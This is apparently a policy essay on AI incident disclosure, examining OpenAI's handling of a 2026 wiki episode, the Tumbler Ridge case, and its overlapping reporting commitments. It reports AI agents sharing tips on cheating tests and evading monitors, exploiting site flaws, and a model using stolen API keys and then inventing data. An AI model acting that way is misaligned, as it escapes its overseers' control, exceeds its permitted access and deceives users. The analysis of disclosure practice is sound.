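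### Each department assumes another has reported

In an experiment reported in John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too. The students who did not go for help were often visibly upset, so indifference does not explain their inaction.

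Company departments have assigned duties, but those duties may not cover a new kind of incident. For example, the security team might assume that the lawyers have told the regulator, while the lawyers assume that government affairs has called the ministry. Government affairs might assume that nothing serious has happened because security hasn't mentioned it. Copying more departments into the first internal message may make this worse unless the message also names who will tell whom.

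### Telling the mechanisms apart

From outside, all five mechanisms can look like the same silence. They would leave different traces inside the company:

| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Label selects the channel | Staff classified two similar events differently and told different people |
| Waiting for complete facts | Records of continued checking, and a notice that contains what the checking found |
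| Uninformed representative | A briefing for an outside meeting that omits an incident colleagues already knew about |
| Caution | Drafts that lose facts from one version to the next, or a refusal to answer a direct question |
| Assumption that others have reported | Two departments that each name the other as the one responsible |

Outsiders rarely see drafts or briefings without a court order, a leak or an official inquiry. Labels are the exception, because companies publicly explain the categories they use. Published evidence will therefore tend to point to labels as the reason information arrived late, partially or not at all, even when something else mattered more.

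### The wiki episode

From 11 May to 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The four outside researchers who documented the episode counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Other published totals range from 15,000 to 18,000. The agents left one another answers and tips on cheating in tests and hiding from monitors. When the site's moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups.

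The researchers came across the activity in late August, but OpenAI had apparently known about it for longer. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before Reuters published its story on 4 September. They said the officials had kept it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to CP24's copy of the story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

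Circumstantial evidence also suggests that OpenAI knew earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew by early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and that crisis can't explain the first days of silence. But Reuters describes repeated visits by employees after the episode, and a visit doesn't show how much the visitor understood.

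OpenAI has not made clear when it learned of the episode. Before publication, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not seen. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* points out that a company that had known about the episode for weeks would not have needed the researchers' report to learn what had happened. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, 5 September, in a post on X, but did not reply when Gizmodo asked whether it had known before Reuters called. It also did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

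There is strong evidence that the way a company labels an incident affects when outsiders hear about it, because OpenAI offered that explanation itself. In a post reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote that misalignment in the Hugging Face case had caused "security impact to us and third parties", so staff followed the usual process for security incidents, started working with Hugging Face immediately and disclosed the breach publicly the next day. They considered the wiki episode misalignment, similar to cases OpenAI had already described in its research publications. In both cases agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on tests. The public heard about the wiki only two months after the activity had stopped.

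The explanation is also convenient, since OpenAI gave it only after the story was out. The facts didn't require the label OpenAI chose, either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the models' actions in that breach as misaligned too. OpenAI distinguished the breach by the damage to someone's security, but the wiki wasn't an easy case by that test either. Swissinfo reports that some of the agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site. A security engineer who had seen those attempts might have classified the episode differently.

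Incidents may also go unreported because they don't fit a legal category. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of these categories cleanly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the EU's AI Act but doubts that every future incident will be.

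Whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the European Commission is disputed. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story, and Swissinfo both take the report to be about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki episode. Regnier's published words, "we have received an incident report", don't name an incident, so the reporters may have understood him differently.

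Euractiv reported a third event, in which, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU's AI Office knew of the matter and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. Staff may also have been waiting until they could confirm or rule out the exploitation, but the public evidence does not establish either explanation.

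There is some evidence of caution in the wiki case, mostly from anonymous sources. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity and met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI answered that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Both statements could be true, because the sources described resistance to a wider probe, while the company denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation of one incident. Nolan summarises Reuters' reporting more strongly, writing that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. Reuters' narrower account is safer to rely on, but it is still an allegation.

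After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI in a letter whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If he is right and whoever handled the letter knew about the wiki, the refusal would be the clearest sign of caution in the affair, because someone would have read the question and decided not to answer it. But the staff who deal with Congress may not have known about the wiki, and lawyers often decline such questions out of habit.

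OpenAI's terms for an independent review of the Hugging Face breach also limited what outsiders could learn. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had a few days on site and could examine roughly the week of the breach. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated and would not have belonged in a report on Hugging Face. That may well be correct, but a reader of a long and candid report on one incident could easily conclude that there were no others.

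OpenAI has not said that its staff were still checking facts about the wiki, or that they assumed a colleague had dealt with it, so either explanation would be a guess. Its post said it was continuing to notify parties whom its models had affected "in less significant ways", but did not mention the wiki's moderator.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the Canadian case, OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about the future shooter's account, which the company closed in June 2025, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The attack came about eight months later, on 10 February 2026.

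The office of British Columbia's premier, David Eby, later said that a provincial official met OpenAI representatives on 11 February to discuss the company's interest in opening an office in Canada, and that the representatives did not mention the account. The premier's office also said that on 12 February OpenAI asked its contact in the provincial government how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

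OpenAI told the police only after the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name had become public, according to Narcity's *Calls to ban AI & social media for youth are growing* (2026). The company also found her second account only after her name was public, according to O'Leary's letter to the federal government, which Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* summarises. An RCMP spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press that OpenAI had got in touch after the shootings.

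How staff labeled the chats explains the June 2025 decision better than anything else on the public record. They treated the chats as a breach of policy, which meant closing the account, rather than as an imminent and credible risk, which would also have meant calling the police. Unlike in the wiki case, the category existed and people argued over it, so staff were making a deliberate decision under a rule rather than following an unquestioned routine.

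Requiring an "imminent and credible" risk can also hold back a report, much as requiring complete facts does. But an engineer who waits another week before reporting a breach will usually know more by then, whereas OpenAI was unlikely to learn more by waiting after it banned the user. Closing her account cut off its main source of further evidence about her, and it failed to notice when she came back under a second account.

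The record shows only that OpenAI's representatives didn't mention the account at the meeting on 11 February. They may not have been told about it, they may have known and kept quiet on legal advice, or nobody at OpenAI may yet have connected the suspect with an account closed the previous summer. The request on 12 February is more informative, because a company that asks a provincial official how to reach the national police probably has no working police contact in that country, or has one that the person asking didn't know about.

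OpenAI said it set a high threshold to protect users' privacy and avoid causing them distress. It is not known whether staff also worried about lawsuits or the company's reputation. A court case could reveal internal messages that would settle the question, and British Columbia was considering suing OpenAI by July, according to Energeticcity.ca's *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

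The last mechanism may have operated between organisations. CityNews reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned the shooter, over a game that encouraged players to go on a virtual shooting spree. The police also had a file on her. Each organisation could have assumed that a better-placed one was watching her, but there is no evidence that anyone reasoned that way.

OpenAI's promises on police contact address only some of these problems. The direct police contact that O'Leary promised on 26 February would help in a situation like the one on 12 February, and better detection of banned users who return might have caught the second account, but neither would have changed the June 2025 decision. She also promised stronger protocols for contacting police "when conversations cross the line into an imminent and credible risk", but that wording is nearly the same as the threshold the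 account had failed to meet. Only looser criteria, which OpenAI says it has since adopted, could have led to a referral. Sam Altman met Eby and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge by video on 5 March. According to Eby, Altman agreed to apologise publicly and to work with the province on recommendations for federal standards, including on reporting users' problematic interactions with chatbots.

In September a journalist from the American magazine Mother Jones published some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, from which he had concluded that the chatbot taught her how to get around its safeguards. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Canada's federal government said the account raised "serious questions" and that the journalist was still waiting for OpenAI's answers. Ottawa's reaction might mean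 that OpenAI had not told ministers what was in the chats, but it might equally mean that the police had the chats and kept them confidential, as they usually would during an investigation.

Vaughan's warning about hindsight applies strongly to this case. The account is publicly known because its owner killed people. OpenAI has presumably closed many other accounts over violent talk whose owners never hurt anyone, and those cases don't make the news. One terrible outcome is a good reason to re-examine the threshold, but it isn't enough to determine where the threshold should be.

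### When is waiting justified?

False alarms are a serious problem when the event a company wants to prevent is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company flags 50,000 accounts a year for violent talk and that ten of the owners will go on to attack someone. If its reviewers were very good, and referred eight of those ten and only 1 per cent of the rest, the police would still receive about 508 referrals, of which about 500 would concern people who were never going to attack anyone. Police would visit some of those people because of a short story or something they wrote while upset.

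The police could reduce that harm by combining the company's information with their own, as they might have done in Tumbler Ridge. A referral is much less intrusive if an officer checks a file first instead of going straight to a visit. But it still gives the police private conversations, and a later correction can't undo that.

The case for sending partial notices early is much stronger for break-ins than for reports about named users, because a mistaken report of a break-in usually harms no individual. If a company tells an agency that one of its AI agents may have got into a website, and this turns out to be wrong, the agency loses some hours of work and the company can send a correction the next day. OpenAI's experience with the Medicare portal supports early notice, since a month of checking still left it unclear whether the agent had obtained credentials.

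The risk of tipping off attackers is a good reason to delay public disclosure but a weak reason to delay privately notifying the owner, who can't fix a flaw without knowing about it. It is also a weak reason for delay in the wiki case, because the agents that misused the site belonged to OpenAI, which could switch them off. A detailed public account of how the agents hid from monitors might have given others ideas, but OpenAI could have left those details out.

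Partial notices can add to false alarms and legal exposure, and recipients may remember the first version and miss the correction. A company can limit these problems if, in its first notice, it separates what staff have confirmed from what they suspect and says when it will send the next update. Someone then has to be responsible for sending that update, or each department will assume that another has sent it.

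Companies still mostly decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents, although governments are demanding change (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A company that decides case by case will tend to do so when its staff are busiest and have the most to lose from being candid, which was the position of OpenAI's executives in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It could instead decide beforehand, for instance, that whenever one of its agents has altered someone else's website, the owner gets a short private message within a few days, however the company classifies the event internally.

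## Do several speakers make a company's commitments less coherent?

A rule of that kind becomes a commitment once the company tells an outside body about it. By October 2026, OpenAI had told many outside bodies how it would handle incidents. Its safety staff had announced a procedure for misalignment, its lawyers were responsible for another document written for regulators, Ann O'Leary had written to a Canadian minister, and Jason Kwon had made promises to an Australian committee. Each commitment may be sensible by itself but inconsistent with the others.

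### Conflict, divergence and drift

Two commitments conflict when a company cannot keep both, which often depends on what other people do. In the Medicare affair, Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without its agreement, while OpenAI was aiming to publish simpler misalignment incidents within six or twelve business days. If both had been firm promises and the agency had withheld its agreement for a month, OpenAI would have had to break one. But OpenAI had set no timetable for complex cases, as Gulf News reports, so its staff could have classified the breach as complex and waited for the agency's agreement.

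Two commitments diverge when they use different thresholds, dates or recipients, even if a careful company could satisfy both. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU code. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The April 2025 version of the company's older Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Staff can comply with both by applying the lower threshold. But a researcher who tells an official that a new model poses no risk of severe harm may mean thousands of deaths, while the official has a threshold of 50 in mind.

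A company's commitments can become inconsistent when it revises one but not a related one. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other companies pledged, in the words of the UK government, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In April 2025, while the Seoul text remained unchanged, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The signatories had allowed for changes of approach if they explained them publicly, and OpenAI did publish the conditions for such an adjustment. But someone who had read only the Seoul text would expect a firmer policy than the framework sets out.

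Different deadlines rarely cause conflicts. If one authority wants a report in five days and another in fifteen, the company can write to both on the fourth day. Conflicts are more likely when one promise requires staff to publish something and another requires them to keep it confidential, so a company should probably watch its confidentiality promises most closely. OpenAI allows its staff to publish a flaw in someone else's software without the vendor's permission if, for example, there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting it, or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. Such broad exceptions make an outright conflict unlikely, but they also mean that a vendor can't rely much on OpenAI's promise of confidentiality.

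### Who can bind a company?

A contract binds a company if someone authorized to sign it does so. It may also bind the company if the signer only appeared to have that authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that a person can act for the company and the company's own conduct caused that belief.

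Suppose a company sends its head of government affairs to negotiate a testing agreement with a ministry, and she agrees to share results within 30 days. If the company has an internal rule that only the general counsel may accept deadlines, but nobody told the ministry, the rule won't do much to release the company from the deadline. An engineer who makes the same offer in conversation at a conference probably doesn't bind the company, because her listener has no good reason to think she can.

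Officials have less power to bind their government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local agent had wrongly told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insurable, and the US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay. A company that receives an informal assurance from a US agency official should therefore check whether that official had the authority to give it.

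Most promises about AI safety are never tested in court as contracts, because companies call them voluntary or word them vaguely, so the law on deceptive statements matters more. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't matter which department made the claim. In 2022 Twitter, already under an FTC order, agreed to pay $150 million over allegations that it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and had also used them to target advertisements. Twitter had earlier called this inadvertent. If that was true, the people who wrote the request and those who ran the advertising system knew too little about each other's work.

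Executives who testify to a legislature risk punishment if they knowingly lie, but testimony doesn't normally create a legal duty to keep a promise. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a company misleads people if it makes a claim in trade or commerce about what it will do without reasonable grounds. But the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 prevents courts from using a committee witness's evidence to question the witness's honesty or intentions. Kwon's promise that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately is therefore probably harder to use in court than the company's blog post of 29 September, which was vaguer on the point.

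Of companies' public commitments, published safety frameworks have become the most binding. Companies first wrote them voluntarily, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, except reasonable statements made in good faith, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act. An OpenAI press officer who tells a journalist that the company followed its framework is making a claim that the attorney general can test, so she needs to know which of the company's two frameworks she means.

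Signatories of the EU code must also define who manages risk at each level of the company. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes a board committee that oversees risk, executives such as the head of research who own it, an executive with no product responsibilities who monitors it, and auditors who provide assurance. The executives who own the risk also manage the response to serious incidents. None of these roles includes the specific job of approving promises to outside bodies.

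### The layers one developer carries

OpenAI's commitments have increased since 2024. The Seoul signatories mostly promised to set thresholds for severe risks. On incidents, they promised little more than to work "toward information sharing", although they also said they would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced testing and research agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

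The EU code followed in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission has published a template for incident reports with fields that match the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A fixed form should help coherence a little, because whoever fills it in has to answer the same questions.

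On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed for their companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

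The one-page accord commits its signatories to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber security and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models don't hack into technical systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the board, which is to see that the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but nobody can enforce them in court. InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026), which translates much of the text into Russian, includes a clause that the measures may need to be put into law over time.

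The accord resembles the EU code in having a board committee and auditors, but the two may use similar words for different arrangements. Under the code, an "independent external" party has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A small audit firm that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail that test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord's signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. At OpenAI, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, while the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews material changes to the same framework. If each body receives its own reports on one model, those reports could differ before anyone outside the company sees them.

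On incidents, four of OpenAI's commitments compare as follows:

| Commitment | Which events | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None named | The public; home government for sensitive details | No date |
| EU code (2025) | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework (September 2026) | Misalignment that OpenAI's reviewers choose to disclose | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or no fixed date |
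| White House Accord (September 2026) | Problems that the controls or auditors find | Board committee | "Promptly" |

These commitments differ on every point, but they are coherent in that OpenAI could keep all four at once. It could also have kept all four without telling Services Australia, the affected party, anything, because Australia is neither in the EU nor OpenAI's home country. Under the misalignment framework, staff consider notifying third parties in complex cases, but the framework sets no date for doing so.

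Another set of commitments falls under a White House framework that outsiders cannot read. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write the framework, which covers voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished by 1 August, but three days later the White House would not say whether it would release the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September a coalition was still asking for it, arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until the framework is published, neither Congress nor the EU can compare what companies accept under it with what they have promised elsewhere.

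### Was there really no standard for reporting misalignment?

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode in September, it said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed one, the EU code.

The objection is only partly right. The code lists misalignment with human intent as a source of systemic risk. But it requires signatories to report serious incidents, and patterns of near misses only when they can reasonably connect them to such an incident. A company may therefore see a good deal of misalignment that the code doesn't require it to report.

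California's law is a better counterexample. Its definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents on the wiki had swapped tips on hiding from monitors. It is doubtful that this raised the risk of a catastrophe, but lawmakers had written a standard for some misalignment, and OpenAI had a framework and an incident plan that referred to it.

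Eleven days later, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI made the narrower claim that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for how developers should disclose examples of misalignment. That seems accurate, because reports under the code and the California law go to authorities, while OpenAI was now talking about publication. The earlier statement was too broad, but it didn't conflict with anything OpenAI had promised. Perhaps whoever wrote it had not asked the compliance lawyers, or the same people had more time to choose their words for the later one.

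### Supporting a rule in one place and opposing it in another

Critics often accuse AI companies of calling for regulation while opposing specific rules. In June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for global AI regulation, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that the company had lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act. In a paper sent to EU officials in 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The two positions can be compatible, since a company may want strict rules for much more capable future models and light ones for a system like GPT-3. Policy staff presumably wrote the paper, while Altman gave the speeches, so the difference may have arisen because different people spoke for the company, but it is just as consistent with a deliberate strategy.

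Other reversals involve only one speaker. In May 2023 Altman recommended to a Senate subcommittee that an agency be created to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later, when another Senate committee asked him about a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, he said it would be disastrous. A licence is a form of prior approval, so he had very likely changed his mind or his strategy.

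Kwon also signed OpenAI's August 2024 letter against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Yet in October 2026 he represented OpenAI at the Australian hearing where the company welcomed mandatory reporting. SB 1047 contained much besides incident reporting, however, and Kwon's main argument was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. The 2026 breaches had also given the company strong reasons to change its position.

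Having several speakers seems a likelier cause of a smaller mismatch. In September, OpenAI's safety staff set no timetable for complex cases, even where a third party might need to know, and in October Kwon promised immediate notice. OpenAI can satisfy both by notifying at once and finishing the investigation later. But an engineer who follows the September procedure could take three weeks to send a notice and believe she had done nothing wrong. If OpenAI hasn't changed the procedure to match Kwon's promise, its commitments have become less coherent.

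### What the scoring studies measure

Researchers have scored companies against their voluntary commitments several times. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments that the Biden administration negotiated from 2023 onwards into a detailed rubric, then looked for public evidence that 16 companies had met each item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. On securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

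The method rewards disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets no points. Security teams have good reasons to say little, and the low score on weights therefore reflects what companies publish more than how safe the weights are.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so most of the companies could improve a lot by borrowing from their competitors.

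The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C+ in the late 2025 edition. One of the index's background sheets, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), covers incident reporting and summarises the EU code's requirements.

None of these studies shows that having several speakers causes a company to break its promises or make inconsistent ones. The researchers scored whole companies and did not record who had made each promise or whether the staff who had to keep it knew about it. OpenAI ranked first in Wang's study although its external work is spread over many people, which if anything counts against the theory. But large companies have more staff to write documents, which raises a score based on public documents. A fairer test would ask readers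 to find contradictions among a company's statements from before and after it began to coordinate them, without telling the readers which period each statement came from.

### Why a contact office might not help

Having several speakers can make a company easier to understand. If a press office had to approve every statement, it might have cut Kai Chen's warning about scaling at maximum speed, and officials would have known less about what OpenAI's own researchers thought. The EU code lists several signs of a healthy risk culture, including open challenge to decisions about risk and no retaliation against staff who give information to the authorities. A company that tries to keep its public statements uniform can easily undermine both.

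Inconsistency can also be deliberate. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations facing incompatible demands often satisfy some people with talk and others with decisions or actions. If a company praises oversight in one capital and lobbies against it in another because each audience likes what it hears, better coordination will only help it do so more smoothly. If executives have openly changed their policy, a contact office could make sure everyone heard about it, but officials who relied on the old position would still have a grievance.

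Coordination between companies carries an antitrust risk that making one company's own promises consistent does not. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

On this evidence, dividing the work among several speakers probably contributes to divergence and drift in a company's commitments, which can happen without anyone noticing. It doesn't explain the large reversals well, because Altman and Kwon each took both positions themselves.

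### A register of commitments

Divergence and drift have a fairly cheap remedy, which is a list of what the company has promised. An entry for Kwon's promise might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording and source | Promise to notify relevant parties immediately and keep them updated; hearing transcript, 6 October 2026 |
| Speaker and authority | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer; name of whoever approved it |
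| Recipient | Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
| Starting event | To settle: first suspicion, or confirmation that an agent entered the system? |
| Deadline | "Immediately"; to settle: how many hours or days? |
| Person who must carry it out | A named incident manager and a deputy |
| Legal status | Voluntary; review when Australia legislates |
| Related commitments | Misalignment framework, software disclosure policy, EU code |
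| History | Revisions, who heard about them, and the date of every notice sent |

The entries marked "to settle" are the most useful part of a register, because someone has to ask Kwon what he meant before the next incident. Listing related commitments helps with drift. For example, the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a partly machine-written database entry, relays a report that OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team. If the report is right and the Head of Preparedness post no longer exists either, a register would show every document that still relies on that post.

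OpenAI already does some of this work. It publishes a changelog within 30 days of a material update to the framework, and after an incident its staff consider whether any voluntary commitment makes it advisable to contact outside parties. They need an up-to-date list of those commitments to do this reliably.

Lawyers may object that a court could order the company to hand over the register. The risk is real but limited if the register holds only what the company has already told outsiders and who must act on it. It should leave out opinions such as Chen's, because researchers who expect colleagues to log every candid remark as a promise will soon stop speaking candidly.

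## How do AI developers organise the reporting of incidents?

A list of promises helps only if staff consult it when something goes wrong, and whether they do depends largely on the company's incident procedures. OpenAI has published three procedures that could apply when one of its agents affects an outsider: the incident section of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy on flaws in other people's software, and the framework for reporting misalignment that it released on 16 September 2026.

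One of the cases OpenAI described that day could fall under all three. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a user gave a model the simple task of looking up some earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys (codes that let one program use another's service) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented some and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

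### From the log to the authorities

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI staff would handle a possible incident by following the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. They might learn of it from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user's complaint, a regulator or a journalist. They would then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams contain the damage and investigate the root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI commits to a retrospective only "if needed".

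Staff also analyse whether any law requires a report and whether other outreach is advisable. If the incident is reportable, they gather information from the investigation and the repairs and send it to the authorities by the legal deadline. This should produce accurate reports, but the company risks missing the deadline if the time limit starts running early. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web. Finding the root cause can easily take longer. OpenAI describes the legal analysis as part of its response, so its lawyers may well start on the first day, but the published text doesn't require them to.

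OpenAI makes one legal entity responsible for compliance in California and another in the EU, but does not say which role is responsible for decisions about an individual incident. The framework summarises the response plan but omits its severity levels and team names. It mentions a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan in a single sentence.

OpenAI employees said that many daily security decisions fall to Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, and that Sam Altman is not closely involved in security (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). If they are right, it is somewhat more likely that Altman hadn't heard of the Medicare breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister.

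It is also unclear how far the framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The framework's risk assessments include them "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The response plan has a broader scope, so it probably covered the unreleased model that got into the Medicare portal, but outsiders can't check this.

### Flaws in other people's software

An incident may also reveal a weakness in someone else's security, such as access keys left where a model can find them. OpenAI announced its policy for such findings in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Staff first confirm that the flaw is real and write up how to reproduce it. A member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product. If the owner doesn't consent to wider sharing, OpenAI may still inform a national computer emergency response team or CISA, the US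 cyber security agency.

OpenAI deliberately sets no deadline for publishing the flaws it finds, because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which maintainers will need longer to fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A fixed deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but an open one gives more time to a volunteer who has just received 40 machine-written bug reports. OpenAI's policy also sets no limit on the time between finding a flaw and first telling the owner. That delay matters more than the publication date to an owner whose system is still open to attack.

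OpenAI sends these notices through a mailing list that only some employees can read. That protects the owner from leaks, but it means someone in government affairs probably won't see that a notice is about to go to a ministry.

The policy covers flaws that staff find by reviewing code, testing a vendor's product or using software internally. It doesn't mention flaws that one of OpenAI's agents has already exploited. Staff could count those as discoveries from internal use, and judging by the Medicare email, somebody seems to have done so.

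### The misalignment framework

OpenAI had no regular procedure for publishing cases of misalignment before September. ITPro quotes the company as admitting that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited until it had several cases or put them in a new model's system card. The oldest of the six cases it released with the framework dated from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, so the public heard about it eleven months later.

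Once an OpenAI employee flags a possible case, senior safety and alignment staff decide whether it needs investigation. Investigators establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, then assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI's target is six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which may require a broader safety review or notice to a third party, go to a larger investigation or "slow track" that has no timetable, Gulf News reports.

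The Indian Express reports that OpenAI can publish a case before it has finished investigating or found a fix. This is the clearest rule on partial information in any of the three procedures, and it is better than waiting for the next system card.

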